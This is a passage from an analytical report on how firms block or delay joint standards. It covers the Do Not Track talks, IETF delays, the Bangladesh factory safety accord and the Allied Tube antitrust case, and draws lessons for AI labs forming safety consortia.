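The second idea was to show advertisements to groups of people with similar interests. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, Mozilla and Stanford researchers had suggested groups of at least 1,024 people and a new kind of cookie (a small file that a site stores in the browser) that could identify a user's group but not the user. The advertisers were open to group advertising, but they wanted to keep using cookies that identified each individual so they could work out who belonged in which group. They said that replacing the system was out of the question.

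### The complaint about Microsoft's default

Advertisers give more weight to a decision by Microsoft. At the end of May 2012, it announced that the next version of Internet Explorer would send the signal unless the user switched it off. Advertisers said they had been willing to respect users' choices, but complained that Microsoft was making this one for them. Microsoft replied that people would see the setting when they installed Windows and could change it. In October, the DAA said its members did not have to honour a signal set by a browser maker.

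The advertisers had a reasonable case. If a user who sends the signal brings in half as much revenue as one who does not, honouring it would cost a company 2.5 per cent of its revenue when 5 per cent of users send it, and 25 per cent when half do. Zaneis told the group in July 2013 that his members were already seeing the signal from 20 to 25 per cent of users and expected it to approach 50 per cent soon. He said the industry had once been prepared to treat the signal as an opt-out, but that this was "no longer tenable".

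In June 2012, within weeks of Microsoft's announcement, the group reached a consensus that browsers should not send the signal by default. This was harder to put into practice because a website cannot tell who switched the signal on. Antivirus programs, browser add-ons and wireless routers could switch it on without asking the user. Shane Wiley of Yahoo pointed out that, according to Mozilla, inserting the signal took only 13 lines of code. He said that many technical experts expected more than half of users to send it, and possibly more than 80 per cent.

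In May 2013 the group discussed a draft framework that had come out of talks between the DAA, browser makers, regulators and some consumer groups. Users would set Do Not Track in the browser's settings and would not be asked about it during installation. Browser makers and others would also try to prevent anyone but the user from setting it. Members could not agree on the limits and doubted that the preventive measures would work.

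The DAA then stopped trying to limit the number of signals and proposed instead that the signal require less of companies. This may have been a sensible response to a problem that nobody knew how to fix. But the default cannot explain the whole dispute, because a writer in the trade magazine Advertising Age had described the industry's narrow reading early in 2012, before Microsoft announced the default.

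### The chairs reject the industry's text

On 10 June 2013 Peter Swire, who had become co-chair the previous November, circulated a draft that he thought could lead to a consensus. The DAA and its allies submitted their alternative on 26 June. According to the law firm Perkins Coie (2013), it would have limited how long companies could keep the specific web addresses a user had visited, but let them keep collecting and using general information about the user's presumed interests, such as travel. Computerworld reported that it would also have let an advertiser keep showing people ads related to what they had viewed on another site. The alternative also removed a sentence from Swire's draft under which targeted advertising would move away from unique identifiers if a reasonable alternative was available.

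The chairs asked members to submit objections to either text by 12 July. Alan Chapell (2013), for example, objected to the June draft and urged the group to start from what he called the industry consensus proposal. Three days after the deadline, the chairs chose the June draft. In a passage quoted in W3C's *Establishing the Meaning of Do Not Track*, they wrote that the industry's text was at odds with the group's "chartered aims and the weight of group consensus". One of their criteria was that a standard should significantly change the status quo, which a proposal designed to preserve most current practice was likely to fail.

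Fielding thought that the chairs had considered the objections to the industry's text but apparently not those to the June draft. If so, they had not established which text drew the weaker objections. But the chairs said they had based their choice on the comments they received, and the June draft was a starting point that members could still amend.

The DAA left on 17 September. Its managing director, Lou Mastria (2013), wrote to W3C that after more than two years the alliance no longer believed the group could develop a workable solution. In a longer excerpt of the letter, published by the Center for Digital Democracy, he accused Swire of rejecting the alliance's efforts "out of hand" and abandoning W3C's accepted procedure. He also quoted Jonathan Mayer, a privacy advocate on the other side of the dispute, who had complained that the group lacked clear rules for making decisions.

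Swire denied the main charge. In a reply quoted by W3C's chief executive, Jeff Jaffe, he said that the group had spent far more call time on the industry's text than on any other proposed change, and that the chairs had explained their decision in about 40 pages. His evidence shows that the DAA got a hearing, but it does not address Mayer's complaint, which was about how the chairs could decide.

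The alliance's departure is good evidence that it had no veto inside the group, because leaving would have given up any power to block the June draft. Next TV's *DAA Exits W3C Do Not Track Working Group* reports that some advertising associations on the DAA's board stayed, so the industry was not entirely united.

### A finished text that few sites used

The group's first charter was due to end in July 2012. W3C's *Tracking Protection Working Group* page shows that W3C extended it three times, to the end of 2016, and then issued a second charter, which it also extended. In June 2014 the DAA asked W3C to drop the effort, according to Associations Now (2014), but W3C carried on. In April 2016 the compliance document became a candidate standard, the stage at which W3C looks for organisations to put a text into practice.

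W3C closed its Do Not Track group on 17 January 2019 and published the description of the signal as a note rather than a standard. W3C's *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)* explains that too few organisations had deployed the signal as defined and that there was no indication more planned to. While drafting the note, members proposed saying that too few W3C members had been willing to implement the standard. Wendy Seltzer, W3C's strategy lead, thought websites had been unwilling. Her account fits the history better, since the major browsers could already send the signal.

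### When waiting helps to choose the better proposal

A delay of this length looks like pure waste, but waiting can have a use. Farrell and Simcoe (2009), in *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization*, treat consensus as a war of attrition, the contest in which each side waits for the other to give up. Two sponsors each have a proposal for a standard. Each knows the quality of its own proposal but not of its rival's, and neither earns anything until one of them concedes. The winner then receives $W$ times the quality of the chosen proposal, and the loser receives $L$ times the same quality. $W$ is larger than $L$ because the winner may own patents on the chosen technology or have a product ready to sell. Farrell and Simcoe measure this vested interest as

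$$v = \frac{W - L}{L}.$$

If the winner gets half as much again as the loser, for example, $v$ is 0.5.

At every moment, a sponsor weighs what it would lose by waiting a little longer against the chance that its rival will concede in that time. The sponsor with the better proposal gains more from winning, so it holds out longer, and the group adopts its proposal when the rival gives up. The sponsors could not reach this result by talking, because each would claim that its proposal was excellent.

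The wait gets longer as vested interest grows. Farrell and Simcoe illustrate some of their results with a Pareto distribution, in which most proposals are mediocre and a few are very good. If the lowest possible quality is 1 and the average is 2, their solution implies that a sponsor with a proposal of quality $q$ concedes after

$$t = \frac{v}{r}\,\ln q$$

years, where $r$ is the annual rate at which both sponsors discount the future. Suppose $r$ is 10 per cent and the weaker proposal has a quality of 1.5. With $v$ at 0.5, agreement takes about two years, and the delay destroys 18 per cent of the standard's value. With $v$ at 1, it takes about four years and destroys a third. If $v$ is any higher, the sponsors would do better on average to toss a coin at the start. Greater patience does not help them either, because sponsors who discount the future half as much simply wait twice as long.

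Farrell and Simcoe assume that both sponsors prefer either proposal to having no standard, but the advertisers probably did not. Their business could continue unchanged without a standard, so waiting took some staff time and travel but lost them no revenue. Someone who holds out under those conditions shows only that they are comfortable without a rule. Farrell and Simcoe caution that sponsors may be willing to wait for reasons other than the quality of their proposals. They note that small firms are often keener than large ones to have a standard, so a war of attrition may favour the large firms' proposals.

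### Measuring delay at the Internet Engineering Task Force

Simcoe (2012), in *Standard Setting Committees*, used the records of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) to test whether commercial conflict slows a consensus body. The IETF, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, also works by consensus without giving each member a veto. The chair of a working group judges whether there is "rough consensus", which in practice means support from well over half of the active participants.

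In the early 1990s the IETF was a fairly small community with many academic and government researchers. As the internet became a business, many companies joined, and their employees' share of participants rose from about half in 1993 to more than 80 per cent in 2001. Some companies brought their commercial disputes with them. Microsoft and AOL, for instance, submitted proposals to the same committee on instant messaging while they were fighting over that market.

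Simcoe's working paper (2010) covers 2,601 drafts that 249 working groups received between 1993 and 2003 and that their authors revised at least once. For each draft, Simcoe counted the days from the first version to the last. Drafts submitted in 1993 that became standards took 490 days on average. Those submitted in 2001 took 1,002 days, and those in 2003 took 703. Over the whole period, the time rose by about 49 days a year.

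Simcoe measured commercial conflict by the share of email domains on each group's mailing list that were commercial (.com or .net) in the year before a draft arrived. He called this the "suit-to-beard" ratio. Companies have more reason to fight when a technology is close to market, because a standard may then favour a rival's product or force them to redesign their own.

A higher ratio might also go with more complicated technology, which takes longer to standardize even without conflict between companies. Simcoe therefore compared standards with the IETF's informational and experimental documents. These go through the same process, often in the same working groups, but the IETF does not endorse them, so companies have little reason to fight over them. If complexity or a slow working group chair were the cause, both kinds of document should take longer in the more commercial groups.

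Only the standards took longer as commercial participation grew. Each additional percentage point of commercial participation in the working groups added 7.8 days to the time a standard took, compared with the other documents. Participation rose by 30 points over the period, which implies a delay of nearly eight months. The effect was strongest in applications and data transport, where companies were developing new products, and weaker in the older underlying protocols.

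The estimate fell to 5.4 days per point when Simcoe compared documents within the same working group. It rose to 12.3 when he allowed for the possibility that authors had moved their most contentious drafts out of the standards track to avoid a dispute. All these estimates are statistically significant, so the link itself seems fairly secure.

It is less clear how much of the slowdown was due to strategic behaviour. The unendorsed documents also took about 31 days longer each year, and fights over endorsement can't explain that. The ratio measures who was on a mailing list, not what they did there. The more commercial groups might also have been given standards that were harder to write in ways that didn't affect their other documents. Some of the extra time may also have produced better standards. In Simcoe's model, unlike the war of attrition, members can make concessions, and some delay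 is worthwhile because the technology keeps improving.

Standards with an author from a university or non-profit organisation took about five months longer than those by company authors, again measured against the unendorsed documents. Simcoe suggests this is because company employees can offer patent licences or trade support across several committees, whereas an academic usually works on only one or two standards and has little to offer. If he is right, companies trade concessions for consent, and this speeds up agreement. But the difference falls to three months and is no longer statistically significant when comparing standards from the same working group, so this is only weak evidence of such trades.

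### What delay was worth to the advertisers

The first of the four questions is whether the advertisers could block the measure. They could not stop the group from adopting a text, but they could stop the text from having much effect. The industry held this power collectively, and a single small advertising network that ignored the signal would have made little difference.

They asked for several things and got different answers.

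| What the industry wanted | What happened |
|---|---|
| The signal off unless the user switches it on | The group agreed in June 2012 but found no reliable way to ensure it |
| Permission to keep building interest profiles of users who send the signal | The chairs rejected the industry's text in July 2013 |
| An end to W3C's work on the signal (requested in 2014) | W3C continued until 2019 |

The second of these was an attempt to get a weaker rule in exchange for consent. According to the chairs, the DAA's text described what its members were prepared to do if a large share of users sent the signal. Accepting it would probably have won more companies' support, but privacy groups considered that version almost worthless. The chairs refused and ended up with a stronger text, but few sites followed it, and unlike the drafters of the EU code, the chairs had no law to fall back on.

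The agreement on defaults is the only clear change the advertisers obtained, and they might well have obtained it without the power to block. There was a good argument for the change, because a signal meant to express a user's preference means less if somebody else sets it. The agreement was also a consensus decision, so privacy groups accepted it.

The advertisers' actions can explain only part of the delay. The DAA left 14 months after the group's original deadline, and the group continued working for more than five years without it. The group also faced a hard technical problem and lost a co-chair at a critical moment, when Swire resigned to join a government task force on surveillance. MediaPost's *Digital Ad Alliance No Longer Aligned, Pulls Out Of Web Privacy Initiative* (2013) notes that Mayer had left too.

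Still, delay can be very valuable to a company that does better without a rule. If the rule would cost it $s$ a year, then postponing it by $T$ years is worth

$$\frac{s\,(1 - e^{-rT})}{r}$$

today. Take a company that would lose $10 million a year and discounts the future at 10 per cent. A two-year delay is worth about $18 million to it, a seven-year delay about $50 million, and never having the rule $100 million. Seven years of talks are therefore worth half as much to this company as defeating the rule completely. Taking part is cheap by comparison. Farrell and Simcoe cite an estimate from 2002 that a medium or large company spends about $50,000 a year on each standards body it belongs to. Even if the true figure were ten times as high, the company could easily afford to keep asking for another round of comments. An AI lab that can already release its models without a joint test is in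 much the same position while the test is under discussion, unless the body has an independent chair or a deadline for deciding.

The formula assumes the company would have had to obey the finished rule. This is doubtful for Do Not Track, because a site could always decline to promise compliance. Delay benefited the advertisers mainly if a finished standard would have led browser makers, regulators or Congress to pressure sites that ignored it. Senator Jay Rockefeller introduced Do Not Track bills in 2011 and 2013, but neither passed. The talks may have given other legislators a reason to wait, though the bills might have failed anyway.

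The status quo did not last either. Apple tightened Safari's automatic limits on tracking in 2017, and Mozilla made Firefox block many tracking cookies by default in 2019. Neither company needed the advertisers' consent, and the new limits applied even to users who had not asked for them.

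## The Bangladesh factory safety accord

Advertisers could wait out the Do Not Track talks because the status quo suited them. The status quo became very uncomfortable for clothing brands that bought from Bangladesh after Rana Plaza, a building full of garment factories, collapsed on 24 April 2013 and killed more than 1,100 people. Two global union federations offered the brands a binding agreement on inspections and repairs. The American retailer Gap said it would sign if the unions changed the terms for resolving disputes. The unions refused and went ahead with about forty other companies, and Gap helped to found a rival scheme with weaker obligations. The brands had further chances to weaken the agreement when it expired in 2018 and 2021, but its successor is still legally binding and now has 300 signatories.

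### From two signatures to forty

Unions and campaigners had wanted an agreement like this since 2010, when a fire at a sweater factory killed 21 workers. *The History behind the Bangladesh Fire and Safety Accord* (2013), by Clean Clothes Campaign and Maquila Solidarity Network, two campaign groups that took part in the talks, describes how the agreement came about. Gap contributed to the text during 2011 but did not sign it. PVH, which owns Calvin Klein and Tommy Hilfiger, signed in March 2012, and the German retailer Tchibo signed a similar version that September.

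The pact had a minimum participation clause, under which it would start only when four major buyers had signed, and only two ever did. Gap's signature would still have left it one short, but every large buyer that stayed out helped keep it from taking effect. No other buyer joined even after a fire in November 2012 killed at least 112 people at another factory, Tazreen Fashions.

Five days after Rana Plaza collapsed, brands, unions and campaigners set up a committee to draft a joint text. When it became clear that the committee would not agree on the unions' main principles, the union federations IndustriALL and UNI took control of the proposal. On 5 May they issued their own version and asked the brands to endorse it by 15 May. H&M, the largest buyer of clothes from Bangladesh, announced on 13 May that it would sign, and almost forty companies followed within days. The new text set no minimum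 number of signatories, so no brand could block it by refusing to sign.

### What the companies agreed to

Under the *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013), each company paid for inspections and training in proportion to the volume of its clothing production in the country, up to $500,000 a year. The cap did not cover repairs. Each company had to negotiate terms with its suppliers that made repairs affordable, whether through its prices, a loan or a direct payment.

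A safety inspector independent of the companies, unions and factories ran the inspections. The steering committee could not interfere with the inspector's work without clear evidence of misconduct or incompetence, and the inspector had to publish each report within six weeks. When the inspector ordered repairs at a factory, the companies that bought from it had to make sure it completed them by a deadline. If the factory kept refusing, they had to stop buying from it.

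The steering committee had up to three union members and three company members, with a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency for labour standards. The committee aimed for consensus but could decide by majority vote, so no company had a formal veto. It had 21 days to decide any dispute between signatories. Either side could then go to binding arbitration, and a court in the company's home country could enforce the result.

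Companies that were ready to sign won some changes to the 2012 version, according to Clean Clothes Campaign and Maquila Solidarity Network. Early signatories got a choice of ways to pay for repairs, and a six-month limit on how long suppliers had to keep paying workers while a factory was closed for renovation. They also removed a requirement to move orders from a factory they had dropped to another one in Bangladesh. In return, they agreed to a five-year programme instead of a two-year one.

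The companies appear to have accepted a longer commitment in exchange for a weaker clause. But according to the same history, they had asked for the five years themselves, so they may have given up little by agreeing to the longer term.

### Gap's offer

Gap said publicly that it was ready to sign the accord "today" if the unions changed how the courts would deal with disputes, according to Reuters' *Gap looks for changes to how disputes resolved in courts*. An executive said this "single change" would bring in all retailers, not only European ones. A week later, Gap's chief executive, Glenn Murphy, told shareholders that the company needed only "very minor accommodations", Bhattacharjee reported in *Gap willing to sign Bangladesh safety accord, if tweaked*.

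Law professors James Brudney and Catherine Fisk wrote in the Los Angeles Times (*Wal-Mart, Gap skirt the issue*, 2013) that Gap wanted expulsion to be the only penalty, in most cases, for defying an arbitration order. They objected that expulsion would release the company from its obligations. Under Gap's proposal, a brand facing an expensive order could have ignored it and left.

Gap had a reasonable worry about lawsuits. FDRA's *Legal Experts Debate U.S. Retailers' Risks of Signing Bangladesh Accord* reprints a New York Times report in which John Coffee of Columbia University says that American companies are generally easier to sue than European ones, because the United States allows class actions and lets lawyers work for a share of the winnings. But he added that a Supreme Court ruling the month before had made it doubtful that foreign workers could sue there over an accident abroad.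 Gap's spokesman also complained that the accord did not specify how a brand and a factory should divide the cost of repairs. Primark's legal director agreed that it was imperfect, but his company signed it.

Gap's proposed change would have applied to every signatory, not just Gap, so its objection could have been genuine. But the provision Gap wanted to change was the one the unions cared about most, after years of voluntary schemes that had failed to make factories safe.

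IndustriALL said it could not amend the agreement to suit the American companies. It could refuse because Europe took about 60 per cent of Bangladesh's clothing exports, according to Reuters, and H&M and Inditex, the owner of Zara, had already agreed to sign. Conceding would also have weakened the obligations of companies that had accepted the original text. Gap's consent probably mattered more in 2012, when the pact had too few buyers, than in the week when many were seeking to join.

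### The rival Alliance

Gap, Walmart and other American retailers turned to talks at the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank. No workers' rights organisation was taking part at the end of May, according to IPS's *Walmart, Gap Seek Separate Safety Standards for Bangladesh Factories* (2013). Gap Inc. (2013) announced the result, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, on 10 July.

| | Accord | Alliance |
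|---|---|---|
| Companies in July 2013 | 67 | 18 |
| Origin | Unions and campaigners wrote the text after consulting companies | North American companies and trade associations negotiated it |
| Paying for repairs | Each company had to make repairs affordable for its suppliers | Members could choose whether to provide loans |
| Workers' side | Half the voting seats, and the right to take a company to arbitration | No meaningful part in designing the scheme, according to IndustriALL |

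The Alliance's figure comes from its own statement, republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The contrast on repairs comes from *Statement on the Walmart/Gap Announcement* (2013), in which four of the Alliance's critics (Worker Rights Consortium, Clean Clothes Campaign, International Labor Rights Forum and Maquila Solidarity Network) quote its documents. The complaint about workers comes from IndustriALL's *Walmart/Gap Bangladesh safety plan*. All five organizations had helped to create or promote the Accord. Gap described the Alliance as accountable through benchmarks and incentives, which are much weaker than a court order.

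The Accord also covered many factories. By early 2018 its inspectors had visited more than 1,800 and found over 118,500 hazards, of which factories had dealt with 83 per cent, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *More than 100 brands sign 2018 Transition Accord in Bangladesh*. The Alliance was smaller but not negligible, since Walmart alone used 279 Bangladeshi factories in 2013.

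The Accord's repair rate does not show that it made a typical factory safer than the Alliance did. That comparison would require both schemes to count the same hazards in the same way. A simple count also gives a blocked exit the same weight as a cracked column. *Binding Power* (Anner 2018) instead counted Accord factories in multi-purpose buildings, which, like Rana Plaza, had not been designed for industrial work. The number fell from 155 in 2014 to 79 in 2018, as production moved from central Dhaka to an industrial zone.

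Companies outside the Accord could also free-ride, because one factory often supplies several brands. Clean Clothes Campaign's *Work to make Bangladeshi factories safe continues, but IKEA refuses to join* (2018) accused IKEA of this, since the Accord covered two of its five main suppliers in Bangladesh. IKEA replied that its own code of conduct was enough. There is no report that Accord members offered IKEA anything to join. The members seem to have accepted partial coverage, like the four labs that leave E out.

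### The tied committee and the two settlements

IndustriALL and UNI soon used the clause that Gap had wanted to change. In July and October 2016, they took two brands, whose names are still confidential, to arbitration. The unions alleged that the brands had neither made their suppliers finish repairs on time nor agreed terms that let the suppliers pay for them. Both brands denied this.

The steering committee could not decide either complaint. In one, all three company members found no merit and all three union members found merit, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Procedural Order No. 2* (2017). The chair from the ILO repeatedly declined to vote, as Desierto (2017) explains in *A Model for Business and Human Rights through International Arbitration*. The brands then argued that the unions had nothing to appeal because a tied committee had made no decision.

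The tribunal rejected the argument in September 2017. Accepting it would have let the three company members protect any brand by voting together, giving companies a collective veto over enforcement that nobody had openly asked for in 2013. The tribunal pointed out that a union member would have had to vote against the unions' own complaint just to get it to arbitration, and it did not believe the signatories had intended such "gamesmanship".

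One brand settled in December 2017 and the other in January 2018. Together they paid more than $2.3 million towards repairs, according to UNI Global Union (2018). Maquila Solidarity Network's *Rana Plaza 5th Anniversary Statement* (2018) attributes the $2.3 million to the second settlement alone and says it was for more than 150 factories. That would be about $15,000 each. In 2013, some experts estimated that repairs would cost an average of at least $500,000 per factory, though factories had probably done much of the work by 2018.

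The settlements are good evidence that the promises bound the companies, because two brands paid money they had resisted paying. They are weaker evidence of what the promises required, since the tribunal never ruled on whether either brand had broken the agreement. Enforcement was slow and expensive. The first settlement took 17 months, and the unions had to deposit €150,000 for the two cases, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Termination Order* (2018). The unions could pursue the cases because an American law firm represented them for free.

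### Renewal as a second chance to bargain

If a firm refused to sign the accord in 2013, the accord still bound the firms that did sign. When the accord expired, all of them were free of it at once, and the unions had to collect every signature again. An expiry date prevents the permanent concessions that favour the veto player in Nunnari's model, but a strong agreement also lapses unless enough parties want to keep it.

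| Agreement | Length | Companies | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 5 years | About 40 at signing, 220 by July 2015 | |
| 2018 | 3 years | 175 at the start, over 190 in total | Wider training, protection of workers' right to organise, optional coverage of home textiles |
| 2021 | 26 months | 77 at the start, over 175 within a year | Possible expansion to other countries, optional faster arbitration |
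| 2023 | 3 years, then 3 more automatically | 300 by September 2026 | Automatic renewal, separate agreement for Bangladesh |

In 2017 the unions asked the brands to sign the next agreement by 7 October, but only about 50 had committed by then or soon after, according to IndustriALL's *Global unions urge more brands to sign new Bangladesh Accord*. Some brands, including Abercrombie & Fitch, had not signed when the agreement took effect in June 2018. The new text was still stronger than the old one in several respects. Brands that disliked it seem to have left instead of bargaining over it, so the unions got a stronger text but narrower coverage.

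Factory owners gained more from this renewal than the brands did. The 2018 agreement was meant to lead to a handover to a national body, but this could happen before May 2021 only if a committee of brands, unions, factory owners, the government and the ILO unanimously agreed that Bangladesh was ready. The unanimity requirement protected the safety rules because the programme would continue if any member disagreed. In May 2018 the committee found that the conditions had not been met, according to IndustriALL's *Bangladesh Accord will continue until government is ready*.

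In April 2018 Bangladesh's High Court issued a restraining order that would have ended the Accord's operations after 30 November, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. In May 2019 the Accord's steering committee agreed with the manufacturers' association to transfer the work to a new organisation, the RMG Sustainability Council. Factory owners, who had only an advisory role under the first Accord, would help govern the council alongside brands and unions, according to IndustriALL's *Bangladesh Accord achievements secured*. The court order may have strengthened the owners' bargaining position, but the Accord had planned some kind of handover anyway.

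The most serious attempt to weaken the agreement came in 2021. According to IndustriALL's *Global unions to withdraw from unenforceable garment factory safety scheme in Bangladesh*, the brands' negotiators wanted to drop the individual accountability of brands and the independent monitoring of them. Clean Clothes Campaign's *Bangladesh Accord* adds that the brands had promised in January 2020 to negotiate a new binding agreement. Both accounts come from the brands' opponents, and the brands may have described their proposal differently.

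This time the unions threatened to walk out, giving notice that they would leave the new council on 1 June, the day after the agreement expired. That made the brands' fallback worse, because without a deal they would have been left with a safety body that no union supported. The brands were also divided. Tchibo, ASOS, Zeeman and Joe Fresh had said publicly that they would support extending the Accord, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, so the unions could hope to go ahead with willing companies as they had in 2013.

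The unions and brands extended the old agreement by three months and then replaced it with the International Accord. The new accord kept the legally binding obligations on companies, according to *IndustriALL Global Union NEWS* (2021). The option of faster arbitration probably helped the unions, since earlier cases had been slow. The brands may have benefited from the short 26-month term, which brought the next negotiation closer, but there is no record of who asked for it.

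The 2023 renewal made such negotiations less frequent by extending the framework agreement automatically after three years. In September 2026 the International Accord (2026) reported that it had 300 signatories, its most yet, which bought from more than 2,000 factories in Bangladesh and Pakistan. The Bangladeshi factories had completed 81 per cent of their repairs on average, but hundreds still had outstanding hazards, according to Textalks' *International Accord reaches 300 brands as Pakistan safety programme expands*. The separate agreement for Bangladesh expires on 31 December 2026. In September the parties were preparing to negotiate its renewal, so the brands have another opportunity to ask for weaker terms.

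Hugo Boss won no reported concession by declining to renew its membership of the Pakistan programme when the other members extended it in January 2026. After months of criticism from unions and campaigners, the company announced in October that it would rejoin at the start of 2027, according to Textalks' *Hugo Boss to rejoin Pakistan accord in January 2027* (2026).

### Who won concessions, and how far the case fits AI

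Gap asked for a specific change in return for signing and did not get it. By May 2013, it could not have stopped the agreement. The early signatories did get changes, and the unions needed at least some of those firms to make the agreement work. This suggests that bargaining power mattered, but the requests also differed. The early signatories asked for help with costs, while Gap asked for weaker enforcement, which the unions might have refused H&M too.

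A bloc of companies has a strong veto only while its members act together. In 2021 the brands together could have blocked a new agreement, and the unions say the brands asked for a much weaker one. The binding obligations survived because the unions were willing to leave and enough brands were willing to sign.

AI labs would find this harder to copy. The clothing brands mainly promised to make other companies repair their factories, and they could enforce this by taking their orders elsewhere, whereas a lab that joins a safety consortium restricts its own product. The nearest equivalent would be for large customers to stop buying from any lab that failed a test. There were also dozens of brands, so the Accord could do without Gap, but an agreement among a handful of frontier developers may not achieve much without one of them.

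The unions made a difference that would be hard to reproduce among competing labs. They did not sell clothes, so they gained nothing commercially from a weak rule, and they had half the votes and the right to take a brand to arbitration. Independent directors might play part of that role in the Standards Authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning, but the companies have announced no outside party with a comparable right to enforce their promises.

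Finally, the Rana Plaza collapse gave the brands a reason to sign quickly. The 2012 pact contained most of the same provisions, but only two companies signed it in over a year, even after the Tazreen fire.

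## The electrical code vote and what competition law allows

The Bangladesh accord's steering committee could decide by majority vote, so no single brand could block a decision. But a firm can still block a measure under majority rule if it can bring enough voters. In 1980, American steel companies recruited 230 people to vote to keep a rival's plastic product out of the main U.S. electrical code, and they won by four votes. In *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that competition law applied to what they had done. Companies can usually lobby a government together against a rule, but they may owe damages if they use their votes in a private body to shut out a competitor. Competition law also makes some concessions legally risky to request, and it may forbid AI labs from agreeing to slow down.

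### A majority for $100,000

Conduit is the tubing that carries electrical wires through a building. Almost all of it was steel until 1980, when Indian Head began selling a plastic version that it said was easier to bend, cheaper to install and less prone to short circuits. To sell it widely, the company needed approval in the National Electrical Code. The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), a private body with more than 31,500 members, revises the code every three years. Twenty-five states adopted the code word for word, and many insurers, inspectors and contractors rejected products that did not meet it.

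The NFPA guarded against capture in the first stage of its review. A panel of technical experts examined each proposal, and no more than a third of the panel could represent a single interest, as Judge Lumbard (1987) explains in *Indian Head Inc v. Allied Tube & Conduit Corporation*, the appeals court's opinion in the case. The panel first rejected plastic conduit, then approved it in December 1979 after more fact-finding and field demonstrations. But members made the final decision at the annual meeting, by a simple majority of those present, and anyone who had been a member for 30 days could vote.

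Allied Tube, the largest American producer of steel conduit, agreed with other steel companies to pack the meeting with recruits. Allied alone signed up 155 of the 230, including employees from divisions that sold no electrical products and the wife of a sales director. The steel companies spent over $100,000 on the recruits' fees and expenses, or at least $435 a vote. Group leaders with walkie-talkies told the recruits when and how to vote. None of the recruits spoke against the plastic, and few had the documents needed to follow the discussion. The meeting sent the proposal back to the panel by 394 votes to 390. If the recruits had not voted and everyone else had voted the same way, the steel companies would have lost by 390 to 164.

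Indian Head appealed to the NFPA's board, which decided that the steel companies had circumvented the rules but not broken them.

Scientists had reason to worry that plastic conduit would burn in a high-rise fire and give off toxic fumes, and a jury later found that Allied had acted at least partly because it genuinely believed the conduit was unsafe. The NFPA approved the conduit for buildings of fewer than three storeys in its 1984 code and for all buildings in 1987. The same height limit in 1980 would have addressed the worry about high-rises, but the steel companies voted to keep the conduit out of every building, which also protected their sales in small ones.

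The steel companies would probably have failed without the power to block, because the experts had already approved the product and the vote was close. They got a delay of three years for small buildings and six for tall ones, but they did not trade their consent for anything.

### Why the steel companies could not call it lobbying

Indian Head sued under the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The jury awarded it $3.8 million in lost profits, which the law triples to $11.4 million. The trial judge then set the verdict aside because he thought Allied had been exercising its right to petition the government.

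American courts protect that right broadly. In 1961 the Supreme Court refused to apply the Sherman Act to railroads that had run a deceptive publicity campaign for laws to hamper the trucking industry. Four years later it extended this immunity to companies that lobby officials. The immunity holds even if the companies act together and want to destroy a competitor, unless the petition is a sham that isn't really meant to influence the government. The trial judge reasoned that the NFPA was much like a legislature, since so many states copied its code into law.

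The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed by seven votes to two. The NFPA had no official authority, its members did not answer to the public, and many of them stood to profit from keeping a product out. Allied had also organised the vote that made the decision, rather than only trying to persuade an independent decision-maker. The Court held that a company with an economic interest has no immunity when it helps decide a product standard for an association of market participants. The company can be liable for the harm the standard itself does in the market, but not for the harm that follows when governments adopt it, for which the jury had awarded nothing.

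Following the NFPA's rules did not protect Allied from liability. The Court said an association cannot make its members' anticompetitive conduct lawful by adopting rules that fail to prevent it. In a footnote, it noted that even Allied's lawyer accepted there would be no immunity if the rules had given the steel companies a veto over changes to the code. A lab that uses a formal veto to keep out a rival's product therefore cannot defend itself by citing the clause that granted the veto.

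The two dissenting judges feared that the decision would discourage honest objections. More than 400 private bodies were writing codes at the time, and the people who understood a product best generally worked for companies that made or sold it. A company that sincerely argued that a rival's product was dangerous might now face a claim for triple damages. The majority replied that companies could still present accurate scientific evidence to a nonpartisan body, since the ruling covered only those who took part in the decision. That assurance is less helpful to a small AI consortium, because the companies that have the evidence also vote.

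Lobbying the government remains much safer. Executives who lobbied President Trump against a federal standards body in 2026 would ordinarily be immune from antitrust liability, even if they acted together to hold back their rivals. But the Court also said that a boycott or an agreement to limit output is not immune just because the companies meant it to spur legislation. Labs can jointly ask Congress to impose a slowdown, but their immunity would not cover an agreement to slow down first to put pressure on Congress.

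### Lawful standards and unlawful favours

Any agreement on a product standard is partly an agreement not to make or buy products that don't meet it. Most courts still judge standards by the "rule of reason", weighing how much a standard harms competition against how much it helps. The Supreme Court said that a private safety standard can have real benefits if it rests on objective expert judgment and the procedure keeps companies with a stake in the result from biasing it.

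Safety may not count as a benefit in this weighing. In 1978 an engineers' society argued that its members could agree not to bid against one another because competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings, and the Court rejected that argument. An antitrust expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) cites this case as a reason the authorities arguably cannot offset lost competition with gains in safety. A consortium therefore has a stronger case if it can show that its test helps customers compare models and leaves the labs free to compete than if it argues that competition itself is the danger.

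Courts condemn a few kinds of agreement, chiefly price-fixing and the division of markets between competitors, without weighing their benefits against their harms. This limits what a firm can lawfully ask for in return for its consent.

| What a lab might request for its signature | Likely treatment under US law |
|---|---|
| A later start date or a technical exemption, with evidence for it | Rule of reason |
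| A test threshold that a rival's model will fail | Rule of reason, with a risk of damages as in Allied's case |
| A limit on how many models a rival releases | Probably an unlawful restriction of output |
| A promise that rivals will stay out of one of its markets | Unlawful division of markets |
| A minimum price, or an agreed surcharge to cover testing | Unlawful price-fixing |

A firm can face legal trouble for making a request even if the others refuse it, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law alongside the Justice Department, has brought cases against companies for inviting rivals to collude.

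The law is thus harshest on the commercial favours that rivals could most easily exchange. A lab that wants something in return for its consent takes less legal risk if it asks for a change to the safety rule, even one that leaves the public less safe.

### When leaving out a holdout becomes a boycott

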